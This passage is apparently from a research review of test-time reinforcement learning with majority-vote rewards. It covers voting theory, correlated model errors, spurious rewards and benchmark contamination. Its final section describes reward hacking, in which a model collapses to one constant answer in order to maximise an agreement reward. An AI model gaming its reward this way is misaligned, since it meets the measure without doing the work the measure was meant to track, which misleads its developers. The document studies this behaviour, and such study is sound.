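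The TTRL paper also concludes that the method could allow "unbounded lifelong learning", but its experiments don't test this. Each run trains repeatedly on a fixed set of at most a few hundred questions, and the paper leaves learning from a continuous stream of new questions to future work.

### Training on the test questions

A test score normally estimates how well a model will do on similar questions it has not seen. A TTRL score doesn't, because the model has already trained on the test questions, though without the answer key. For example, 40.2% on AIME 2024 is the accuracy of a model that first generated thousands of attempts at each of those 30 problems. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it unfair to compare TTRL with models trained on other labelled questions.

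If the aim is only to solve a particular set of problems, training the model on them is legitimate. Researchers should then compare the result with other ways of using computation on the same problems, such as voting. To claim that the model has become better at mathematics in general, they have to test it on problems it was not trained on.

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and measured its greedy accuracy on the others. Accuracy improved substantially in every case. They take this as evidence that TTRL does not rely on overfitting, and it does rule out the model having merely memorised answers to the training questions. However, this was a base model, and learning to complete an answer in the right format would help on all of the benchmarks, so the transfer results don't separate better formatting from better mathematical reasoning.

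Bai and colleagues worried that repeated training on a fixed set of questions could make a model too dependent on the questions' wording. They had the model rephrase the questions as it trained, and Qwen3-4B scored 90.3% on MATH-500, compared with 85.0% with plain TTRL. The improvement is consistent with their concern, but the rephrased questions also gave the model more material to learn from.

An experiment by Li and colleagues lets us estimate how far the gains spread within a benchmark. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a random 35% of the questions and tested it on all of them. Their tables don't include the untrained model, so the first column below uses Wang and colleagues' scores for it. All figures are single-sample accuracy in per cent.

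| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on 35% of the questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 78.3 |
| AMC | 43.1 | 46.1 | 50.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.2 | 15.2 | 21.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 16.5 |

If training helped only on the questions the model practised, training on 35% of the questions should produce about 35% of the full gain. On MATH-500, it produced about 85%, so most of the improvement carried over to questions outside the training set. On the two AIME sets, it produced about 34% and 28%, as one would expect with no transfer. AMC was only slightly higher, at 42%.

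These estimates are rough because the two groups sampled at different temperatures, and on a set of 30 problems the results depend a lot on which ten or so the program happens to pick. But the estimates suggest that the original paper's most prominent gains, those on the hardest problems, may be the least likely to carry over to new problems.

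## When is the most common answer the right one?

If a model's votes don't change its parameters, whether its majority answer is correct is a question about voting. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave the first mathematical answer in 1785, for juries choosing between two verdicts.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem has two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls competence and independence. Competence means that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that it is above one half. Independence means that learning whether one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

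With 15 votes, a correct majority needs at least eight correct votes. If each voter is right with probability $p$, the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{15-k}$$

where $\binom{15}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick which $k$ voters are right. For $p = 0.6$ this comes to about 79%, so the group does much better than any one of its members. For $p = 0.4$ it comes to about 21%, and the group does much worse. As the number of votes grows, the share of correct votes settles close to $p$, so the result depends on which side of one half $p$ lies.

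The theorem also assumes that one verdict is correct regardless of what the jury decides. The restaurant bill meets that assumption, but people disagree about whether contested moral questions do.

### More than two possible answers

Most mathematics problems have far more than two possible answers. List and Goodin (2001) extended the theorem to this case in *Epistemic Democracy*. If each voter chooses independently and is more likely to pick the correct option than any single wrong one, the correct option is more likely than any other to get the most votes. Its chance of winning approaches 1 as voters are added, even if each voter is right less than half of the time.

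The table uses their calculations. It shows how often, in per cent, the correct option gets more votes than every other option.

| Chance of a vote for each option, correct one first | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34, 33, 33 | 26.8 | 33.8 | 35.8 | 40.7 |
| 40, 35, 25 | 41.0 | 60.5 | 69.2 | 83.4 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 51.2 | 77.0 | 87.3 | 98.0 |
| 30, 20, 20, 20, 10 | 36.0 | 65.3 | 81.2 | 98.0 |

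The gap between the correct option and its closest rival strongly affects how often the vote is right. With 301 voters, a group whose members are right 30% of the time picks the correct option more often than one whose members are right 40% of the time but choose one particular wrong option 35% of the time. The theorem guarantees little when the gap is tiny. In the first row, the correct option is more likely to win than any other, but even 301 voters usually fail to pick it.

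Suppose a language model answers a problem correctly in 25% of its samples. If the errors are split evenly among ten wrong answers, at 7.5% each, the correct answer wins a vote of 64 samples, the number TTRL uses, more than nine times out of ten. If instead 35% of the samples make the same mistake and the remaining 40% are spread over other wrong answers, each below 10%, the correct answer wins about 13% of the time with 64 samples and less than 2% of the time with 256. Pass@1, the accuracy of a single sample, is 25% in both cases, so a developer can't use it to predict whether voting will help.

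### Numbers and multiple choice

When the answer is a number, unrelated mistakes usually produce different wrong answers, as with the three wrong totals for the restaurant bill.

A question with four options has only three wrong answers, so unrelated mistakes often produce the same one. Two samples that each pick a wrong option at random agree a third of the time. Test writers also try to make the wrong options, known as distractors, attractive to someone who half understands the subject, which makes mistakes more likely to match.

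The number of options in a multiple-choice question also sets a minimum share of votes that the correct answer needs to be the most common. With four options, it needs more than 25%. Between 25% and 50%, whether it wins depends on how the model's errors are split among the wrong options. A correct numerical answer has no such minimum and could win with 5% of the votes if every wrong number gets less.

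This contrast rests more on a counting argument than on direct experiments. Raw agreement between models depends on the number of possible answers and on how tempting the wrong options are, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusts for both when measuring how often models make the same mistake. TTRL's gains are small on GPQA compared with competition mathematics, which is consistent with the contrast. However, GPQA also requires more scientific knowledge, so the answer format may explain only part of the difference.

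The most common answer can be wrong even when answers are numerical, because a misleading phrase in a problem can lead most samples to the same wrong number. *Beyond Majority Voting* reports that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks.

### Two sources of error in a vote

A pseudo-label can be wrong because the population majority (the winner under unlimited sampling) is wrong, or because the sampled majority differs from it. In their 2026 study of label reliability, Wang and colleagues separate these errors for questions with two possible answers. They define three quantities for each question:

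- $B$, the population-majority bias, is 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right.
- $V$, the finite-sample variation, is the probability that the majority among $m$ samples differs from the population majority.
- $U$ is the probability that the pseudo-label is wrong.

The three are related by

$$U = B + (1 - 2B)\,V$$

Unrepresentative samples are the only way to get a wrong label when the population majority is right ($B = 0$, so $U = V$), and the only way to get a right label when the population majority is wrong ($B = 1$, so $U = 1 - V$).

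Wang and colleagues also show that $V$ shrinks exponentially with the number of samples:

$$V \le \exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho - \tfrac12\right)^2\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that a single sample is correct. $V$ is usually much lower than the bound. In the table below, the model is correct either 60% or 40% of the time on a question with two answers. The two cases have the same $V$ because both accuracies are equally far from one half.

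| Samples | Upper bound on $V$ | Actual $V$ | Chance of a wrong label, $\rho = 0.6$ | Chance of a wrong label, $\rho = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 74% | 21% | 21% | 79% |
| 51 | 36% | 7% | 7% | 93% |
| 101 | 13% | 2% | 2% | 98% |

More samples reduce $V$ in both cases but leave $B$ unchanged. Across a set of questions, the share of wrong labels therefore approaches the share of questions on which the population majority is wrong, and extra sampling can't reduce it further.

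If a question has more than two possible answers and the population majority is wrong, an unrepresentative vote can still produce a wrong label, because the most common answer in the vote may be a different wrong one. The chance of a wrong label is then at least $1 - V$.

The votes contain information about $V$. If 31 of 32 samples agree, another 32 would almost certainly have the same winner, while a split of 17 to 15 could easily reverse. Wang and colleagues use the vote share in their training method to indicate how stable the label is.

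We can't determine $B$ from the votes in the same way. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 80% of its samples on each of two questions, and "yes" is correct for only one of them. Any rule that uses only the votes must treat the two questions alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. The link Huang and colleagues found between vote share and accuracy doesn't remove the problem, because they needed an answer key to find it and it may not hold for another model or a harder subject.

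### Independent samples with shared errors

When a model with fixed parameters answers the same question repeatedly, its samples are independent because the sampling program makes fresh random choices each time and doesn't use the other samples. If you already know how probable each answer is, seeing the first sample doesn't help you predict the second.

Without the answer key, nobody knows how likely the model is to be right on a particular question. If the first sample turns out to be wrong, the question is probably hard for this model, and the next sample is more likely to be wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same effect in juries. Even jurors who vote in secret and don't influence each other can make the same error because they heard the same misleading witness. For samples from one model, the common causes of error are the wording of the question and the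 model's parameters.

Condorcet's two conditions are hard to satisfy together. A model's samples for a single question are independent, but on difficult questions they fail the competence condition, which requires each sample to be right more than half of the time. Averaged over many questions, the model may be right more than half of the time, but its samples are no longer independent.

Suppose a test has ten questions with two options each, and the model is right 60% of the time on average. If it is right 60% of the time on every question, a majority vote among 15 samples gets about 79% of the questions right. If it is right 90% of the time on six questions and 15% of the time on the other four, the vote gets almost exactly 60% right. Voting gains nothing in the second case because it fixes the occasional errors on the six questions but removes the occasional correct answers on the other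 four.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result for two possible answers. As the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance of a situation where voters are right less than half the time. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) finds that with many possible answers, vote accuracy approaches the share of questions where the correct answer is the most common one.

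The same paper measures how strongly correctness clusters by question and finds correlations between 0.53 and 0.97. A standard formula converts $N$ votes with correlation $r$ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

At those correlations, 64 samples are equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.9 independent votes. The formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question, not how much voting improves accuracy. Voting still raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K by 18 points, because on many questions the right answer was the most common one without being close to certain.

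### Votes among different models

If a model's samples share its errors, adding votes from other models can help, but the benefit is limited because different models often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They compared pairs of models on the questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the two picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

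*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at the 160 questions, out of roughly 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, that all 37 models in a group got wrong. On one question, all 37 picked the same wrong option out of nine, and on six others, 36 of them did. Some of these cases could be mistakes in the answer key, which would make correct models appear to share an error.

Shared errors also limit the use of models as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models chose the better of two responses. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Between a leading model and an open-weight one (a model whose parameters anyone can download), the correlation was only 0.07. Adding open-weight judges makes the votes more independent but doesn't always make the majority more accurate,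 because the leading models are more often right on that test.

A vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. On the Colombian law benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to these shared errors, though part of the gap may come from weaker models outvoting the best one.

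Adding other models still gives more independent errors than sampling the same model again. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates an underlying error correlation of about 1 between repeated samples from one model, and lower but clearly positive correlations between different models. To predict which models fail together, Tieman and Markou used a file-compression program to detect shared patterns in 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts. Across ten unrelated benchmarks, even the most dissimilar pairs agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. The study didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models improves the vote.

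### Voting on hard science questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often a vote makes a model less accurate on individual questions. He had two small models answer each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, 64 times. For each question, he compared the accuracy of a single answer with the accuracy of a vote among 64.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
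|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy of a single sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of the vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average slightly, which is possible because the gains can be larger than the losses. When a wrong answer is the most common, the correct one has less than half of the votes, so voting among many samples can lower accuracy on that question by at most about 50 points. When the correct answer is the most common with a little over 25% of the votes, voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. The questions where accuracy fell also include some with tiny losses, such as those the model almost never answered correctly.

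Someone who only wants the highest total score on this test should therefore still use voting, although the benefit is small. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna set aside to confirm his early findings, voting did not change Qwen's average. For training, the accuracy of the vote matters more. If a developer used these majority answers as pseudo-labels, about 63% of Qwen's labels and 69% of Llama's would be wrong.

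A high vote share did not reliably indicate a correct label either. The table shows how often the winning answer was correct at each level of agreement, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Share of samples that gave the winning answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 33.9% (56) | 30.4% (79) |
| 50% to under 75% | 27.7% (83) | 33.3% (84) |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% (59) | 28.6% (35) |

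Qwen's most common answer was more likely to be right when agreement was strong, but even then it was wrong almost half of the time. Llama's three figures are too close together, and based on too few questions, to rank. Vote share was less informative for both models than it had been for PaLM on grade-school mathematics.

Bahuguna also tested whether a few samples could show which questions needed a full vote. His rule drew eight samples and accepted their most common answer if it had at least 75% of the votes. Otherwise, it took the most common answer among all 64. The rule needed about a third fewer samples than a full vote but was no more accurate.

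Bahuguna then tested whether the probability the model gave to the letter it chose could help identify correct answers. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the odds in favour of the chosen letter were typically hundreds of millions to one. Over the whole benchmark, 82% of correct samples showed very high confidence, compared with 76% of incorrect ones. Among samples for the same question he found no detectable difference, so the probability did not help in choosing between conflicting answers. He infers that the model's reasoning has usually determined the answer well before the model writes the letter. This could also explain why weighting votes by probability made almost no difference for PaLM.

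An earlier version of the paper attributed the failure of these signals solely to the models' confidence not tracking correctness. Bahuguna has withdrawn that explanation and now says he can't explain why agreement is such a poor guide on GPQA. The benchmark's plausible distractors probably contribute, since they lead many samples to the same wrong answer.

The study covers one multiple-choice test and two small models not specially trained for long reasoning. One of them, Llama, scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna also tried to include three reasoning models, but one was unavailable from the hosting service and the other two didn't finish their answers within an affordable length limit.

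Stronger models get more questions right, so wrong majorities should be rarer, but their remaining errors can be just as consistent. In a 2026 study cited by Bahuguna, Zhang and colleagues gave financial questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered about nine in ten correctly. The researchers reworded each question several times without changing its meaning. In 60% of the errors, the model's answers were at least 80% consistent across the wordings, and the two models shared these consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were unrelated.

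## Why can training help when the majority answer is often wrong?

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started TTRL on AIME 2024, the majority answers it used as labels were correct on only 37% of the problems, yet its accuracy more than tripled. Zuo and colleagues explain this by pointing out that 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training, even though most of the labels were wrong.

### Lucky hits

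The rewards are more accurate than the labels because of lucky hits, which are wrong answers that correctly get a 0 when the label is a different wrong answer. Lucky hits are common when a model makes many different mistakes. Before training, the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the model's predictions on AIME, so most samples failed to match the label whether or not the label was right. Label accuracy rarely went above 50% during the run, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

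Zuo and colleagues add that a weaker model may get more accurate rewards because it makes more mistakes. This counts against reward accuracy as a measure, because in the extreme case, a model that never found the right answer and rarely repeated a wrong one would get almost perfectly accurate rewards and learn no mathematics from them. The 92% figure also needs a baseline. The untrained model was right in about 13% of its samples, so giving every sample a reward of 0 would be roughly 87% accurate, even though every GRPO advantage would then be zero.

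In an invented example of what lucky hits leave out, a model writes ten samples for one problem. Three share a wrong answer, two are correct, and the other five each give a different wrong answer, so the shared wrong answer wins the vote.

| Samples | Reward from the vote | Reward from the answer key | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with the shared error | 1 | 0 | +1.53 | −0.50 |
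| 2 correct | 0 | 1 | −0.65 | +2.00 |
| 5 with other errors | 0 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.50 |

Five of the ten rewards are right, and all five are lucky hits. But GRPO makes the shared error more probable, and it penalizes each correct sample exactly as much as each scattered mistake.

Higher reward accuracy can even come with a stronger push toward the wrong answer. If only two samples share the error, one is correct and the other seven give different wrong answers, reward accuracy rises to 70%. The advantage of each sample with the shared error also rises, to +2.00, because GRPO gives more weight to a reward that few samples receive.

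Reward accuracy weights every reward equally, so it doesn't show which samples got the wrong ones. When a question's label is wrong, every correct sample gets the wrong reward. Lucky hits suppress scattered errors, but they can't help the correct answer overtake the wrong majority answer. If the model improves on such a question, the improvement must come from something else, such as the rewards on other questions.

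### What repeated voting does to a single question

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worked out how training on majority rewards changes a model if nothing else interferes. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer.) They use the term "sharpening" for the way this training moves probability towards answers the model already favours.

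Let $p$ be the probability that one sample ends in the majority answer. Training tries to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their earlier values. If the label stays fixed, the best solution multiplies the probability of every sample that reaches the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The majority answer's new probability is

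$$p^{*} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

A real update covers only part of the distance from $p$ to $p^{*}$. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Majority stability:** the same answer wins the vote at every step.
- **Effective learning:** every update makes that answer more probable. The proof needs slightly more than this, namely that each update covers at least some fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance to $p^{*}$.

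Under these assumptions, $p$ approaches 1. Late in training, each update multiplies the gap, $1-p$, by at most about $1-\eta_{\min}(1-e^{-1/\beta})$, so the gap shrinks geometrically. In the limit, the model gives only the answer that won the first vote, and the solutions that lead to that answer keep their original proportions relative to each other.

In the ten-sample example, the shared error starts at 30% and the correct answer at 20%. With $\beta = 1$, chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, three complete updates raise the shared error to 54%, 76% and 90%, and lower the correct answer to 13%, 7% and 3%.

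He and colleagues checked the prediction on four MATH-500 problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 samples per update. The majority answers started with between 7% and 15% of the samples and had between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 updates, and the majority answer never changed on any of the problems. With that many samples, though, chance has almost no effect on which answer wins. With eight samples, an answer that has 7% of the probability could easily lose.

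The theorem also treats each question in isolation, and majority stability rules out corrections from the start. If majority stability held for every question in a benchmark, a trained model could be no more accurate than the original model's vote with unlimited samples. Another comparison in the same paper shows trained models doing better than a large vote. Before training, a vote among 1,024 samples was right 37.3% of the time for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 50.8% for the 7B model. After TTRL, single samples were right 48.9% and 68.1% of the time. (The paper gives the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained scores are identical to the original TTRL results on AMC, so the figures are probably for AMC.) For the smaller model, a vote among 16 samples was right 38.1% of the time, which is higher than the original TTRL paper implied, so the trained model's margin over the vote is about 11 points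 instead of 20. That is still too large a gain for training that only reinforces the original majority answers.

### Training on wrong answers can improve other problems

The missing part of the explanation is how training on one question affects the model's answers to others. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, again one at a time. The reward favoured samples to which the model gave a high average probability per token, instead of relying on a vote. Training changed whether the model's greedy answer was correct on only three of the 25 problems, with two becoming correct and one becoming incorrect. On the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it already gave.

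They then picked six problems on which the most highly rewarded sample was usually wrong, trained on each separately, and tested the model on two different problems. It went from wrong to right on both. The result is striking but small, and the two test problems were a favourable choice because the model had also gone from wrong to right on them when it trained on them directly.

In a larger experiment that used majority votes, He and colleagues searched about 17,000 competition problems for ones where a model's majority answer among 64 samples was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They trained the same model on 32 of these. One or two labels were correct at a few early steps, and none were after 100 steps. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose.

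Lucky hits can't explain this, because when a wrong answer has over 40% of the samples, at least 40% of the rewards are wrong, and that proportion grows as the model gives the answer more often. The labels also can't have taught the model how to solve the 32 problems, so whatever it learned must have been general enough to help elsewhere.

He et al. conclude that sharpening carries over to other problems. Training makes the model more likely to give its preferred answer on every problem, which helps wherever that answer is right. But as with TTRL's transfer results, the model may simply have learned to write complete, readable answers.

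### Shorter answers and better formatting

Some of the clearest evidence comes from the original TTRL paper, in which Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels.

| Difficulty | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Average length before (tokens) | Average length after (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 | 71.2 | 2,339 | 624 |
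| 2 | 33.0 | 76.2 | 2,125 | 614 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 76.3 | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 58.7 | 1,775 | 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 | 39.2 | 1,751 | 985 |

They point out that the gains shrink as the problems get harder, and infer that the model lacks the knowledge to learn from the hardest ones. Knowledge is probably not the only factor, because before training the model did worse on the easiest problems than on those at levels 2, 3 and 4. Its answers to the easiest problems were also its longest, averaging 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072, which suggests that many rambled or were cut off. Training shortened those answers by almost three quarters, and accuracy rose by 45 points.

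A model can learn to finish and state an answer even when the majority answer it trains on is wrong. A sample with no usable answer can't match a numerical label, so it gets a reward of 0, while every sample that gets a 1 has finished and stated an answer. If stating an answer is mostly what the model lacked, it can learn to do so nearly as well from a wrong label as from a right one.

The text around a question also affects accuracy. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two Qwen2.5 base models on MATH-500 with and without the official chat template, the fixed text and markers that present a question as part of a conversation. Both models were much less accurate with the template. When the researchers compared the results of reinforcement learning with the untrained model's greedy score without the template, most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain disappeared.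 Training had largely restored the accuracy the model already had when given the bare question.

### Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers

If habits like these produce most of the gain, rewards with no information about the right answer should also raise accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five reward rules. They trained on a separate set of math problems and measured accuracy on MATH-500.

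| Rule | A sample earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | it matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority answer | it matches the untrained model's most common answer among 64 | 27.1 |
| Wrong majority | it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a virtual coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts any answer at all in a box, as the instructions ask | 13.8 |

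For the wrong-majority rule, Shao and colleagues used an answer key to find the questions the majority got wrong, then trained the model only on those, with the wrong majority answers as labels. The model still improved almost 90% as much as it did with ordinary majority labels. So for this model and benchmark, it made little difference whether the majority was right.

The format rule alone gave about half the majority rule's gain. Prompting also had a large effect without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the project's web page, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt (apparently percentage points, as in the paper).

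Shao and colleagues found that training also strengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning by writing Python code, which it has no means of running. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers used code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training on any of the spurious rewards, about 90% or more of its answers used code. Prompts and rewards that directly encouraged code also raised accuracy.

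However, more frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain. If answers with code and answers without it had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and using code every time would have added under 12. The random rule added 21.4 points, so at least one of the two kinds of answer must also have become more accurate.

Rewards assigned by coin toss can reinforce what a model was already likely to write, even though the upward and downward pushes might be expected to cancel over many tosses. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping in GRPO. Once a token's probability has moved 20% from its starting value, clipping blocks pushes that would move it further away but still allows pushes back. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token that starts at 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02,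 which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit ever takes effect and the token tends to drift upwards. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both within reach, and shows no such drift.

Training with spurious rewards helped only models that already had useful behaviors to reinforce. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved under every reward rule except the random one, which worked less reliably. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when rewards were based on true answers. With spurious rewards, the Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse.

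Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL itself on ten models. It consistently helped the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not help the others. Zuo and colleagues report better results outside the Qwen family, including a rise from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. So TTRL can work on other models, but its success with them seems to depend more on the settings.

### Test questions seen in pretraining

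Memorised answers could also explain Qwen's results. The web text used to pretrain language models may contain benchmark problems and their solutions, which researchers call contamination. If a model has memorised an answer, almost any training that makes its most likely output even more likely could make it give that answer more often.

Wu and colleagues looked for contamination by giving models the first 60% of each problem and checking whether they could supply the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems for which they did.

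| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen's score on truncated problems was 2.0%. These results are hard to explain without memorisation.

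To see what rewards do when the model can't rely on memory, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five or ten steps. Because the answers often have many decimal places and exact matches are very rare, they gave partial credit for close answers. Rewards based on the true answer produced steady improvement, with the model eventually surpassing the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards and rewards for wrong majority answers gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these faded at ten steps. Rewarding inaccuracy quickly ruined performance.

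They conclude that contamination is the main reason spurious rewards work on Qwen. The audit supports this better than the training experiment does, because long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in ways besides being new. For example, habits such as stating the answer in a box may matter less in arithmetic. The experiment also didn't test ordinary majority rewards, where many labels are right, so it doesn't show that TTRL would fail on unfamiliar problems.

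*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links particular layers of Qwen to a switch from reasoning to recall. For those tests, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumes much of what the researchers need to prove, since a model that had really learned something would show the same pattern. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead uses training problems from sources not on the published list for Qwen2.5-Math. It finds that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is, and do not exploit any information in the reward.

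AIME 2025 is a better test of how much contamination matters because its problems are newer than the models Shao and colleagues studied. On AIME 2024, random rewards and wrong labels each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true answers. On AIME 2025, true answers had a clear advantage, and the other reward rules changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, as one would expect if part of the AIME 2024 gains came from memorization.

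TTRL has nevertheless produced gains on AIME 2025, such as the one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct described earlier. Wu and colleagues found no sign that the base version of that model could complete the text of those problems when given the first 60%, so the improvement probably didn't come from memorised answers. Contamination probably inflates Qwen2.5's results on MATH-500 and AMC, where many of the largest gains occurred, but it probably doesn't account for all of TTRL's effect.

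### Which models learn from majority rewards

Rahman, Shen and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). They trained the models on 1,024 problems with majority rewards and tested them on separate benchmarks. Only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved, on both mathematics and science. The other models failed, although Qwen2.5-3B improved temporarily on science.

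This is a harder test than TTRL, which trains on the test questions themselves. That may be why general-purpose models did worse here than in the studies by Zuo's and Wang's groups. The test was easier in one respect, because Rahman and colleagues used an answer key to remove every problem that a model solved in none or all of 16 attempts, which someone with unlabelled questions couldn't do.

They also measured how many wrong labels a model can tolerate by starting with true answers and replacing a chosen share with the model's own most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept improving with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama's results got worse once half the labels were wrong. Reward accuracy would not have revealed this difference, because it depends on how spread out a model's wrong answers are, not on what the model can learn from the remaining correct labels.

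Llama's solutions to the training problems were more diverse than Qwen's, and it reached high rewards sooner, so its weakness wasn't a lack of variety. But when another language model checked whether the written reasoning supported the final answer, Llama's correct answers in mathematics failed the check much more often than Qwen's. Rahman and colleagues infer that Llama was memorising answers to the training problems, while Qwen was improving methods it could use elsewhere. A language model's judgement is imperfect evidence for this, so they also tried to give Llama what it seemed to lack.

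They continued pretraining the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning or only the final solutions. After both the extra pretraining and fine-tuning on full reasoning, majority rewards improved Llama's results on all three benchmarks they plotted. The gains were modest when the model was fine-tuned on full reasoning without the extra pretraining. When it had the extra pretraining but was fine-tuned only on final solutions, majority rewards brought no substantial gain.

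This comparison weakens the idea that exposure to test questions is enough for this training to work. Both versions of Llama had been trained on the same 52 billion tokens, including any benchmark problems among them, but only the one also trained on full reasoning learned much from its own majority answers. That extra training used ground truth, because Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

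## When does training on agreement make a model worse?

Training on agreement makes a model worse if it continues after agreement no longer indicates that an answer is correct. In several experiments, accuracy first rose about as fast as it does in training on true answers, then fell, in one case until the model answered every question with the same number. How soon accuracy falls depends on the number and difficulty of the training questions and on the starting model.

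### The shortcut

The majority-vote reward compares a model's samples only with each other. A model that gets the restaurant bill right in five of eight samples earns an average reward of 5/8, but it would earn the maximum of 1 if it answered "1" in all eight. Always answering "1" would earn the maximum on every other question too. With an answer key, it would earn a reward only on the few questions whose answer is 1.

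Shafayat and colleagues note that a model trained with their method can maximize its reward by giving the same response to every question. They expect long training to produce this behavior if it is easier to learn than real mathematical skill. This is an example of reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without improving what the reward was supposed to measure.

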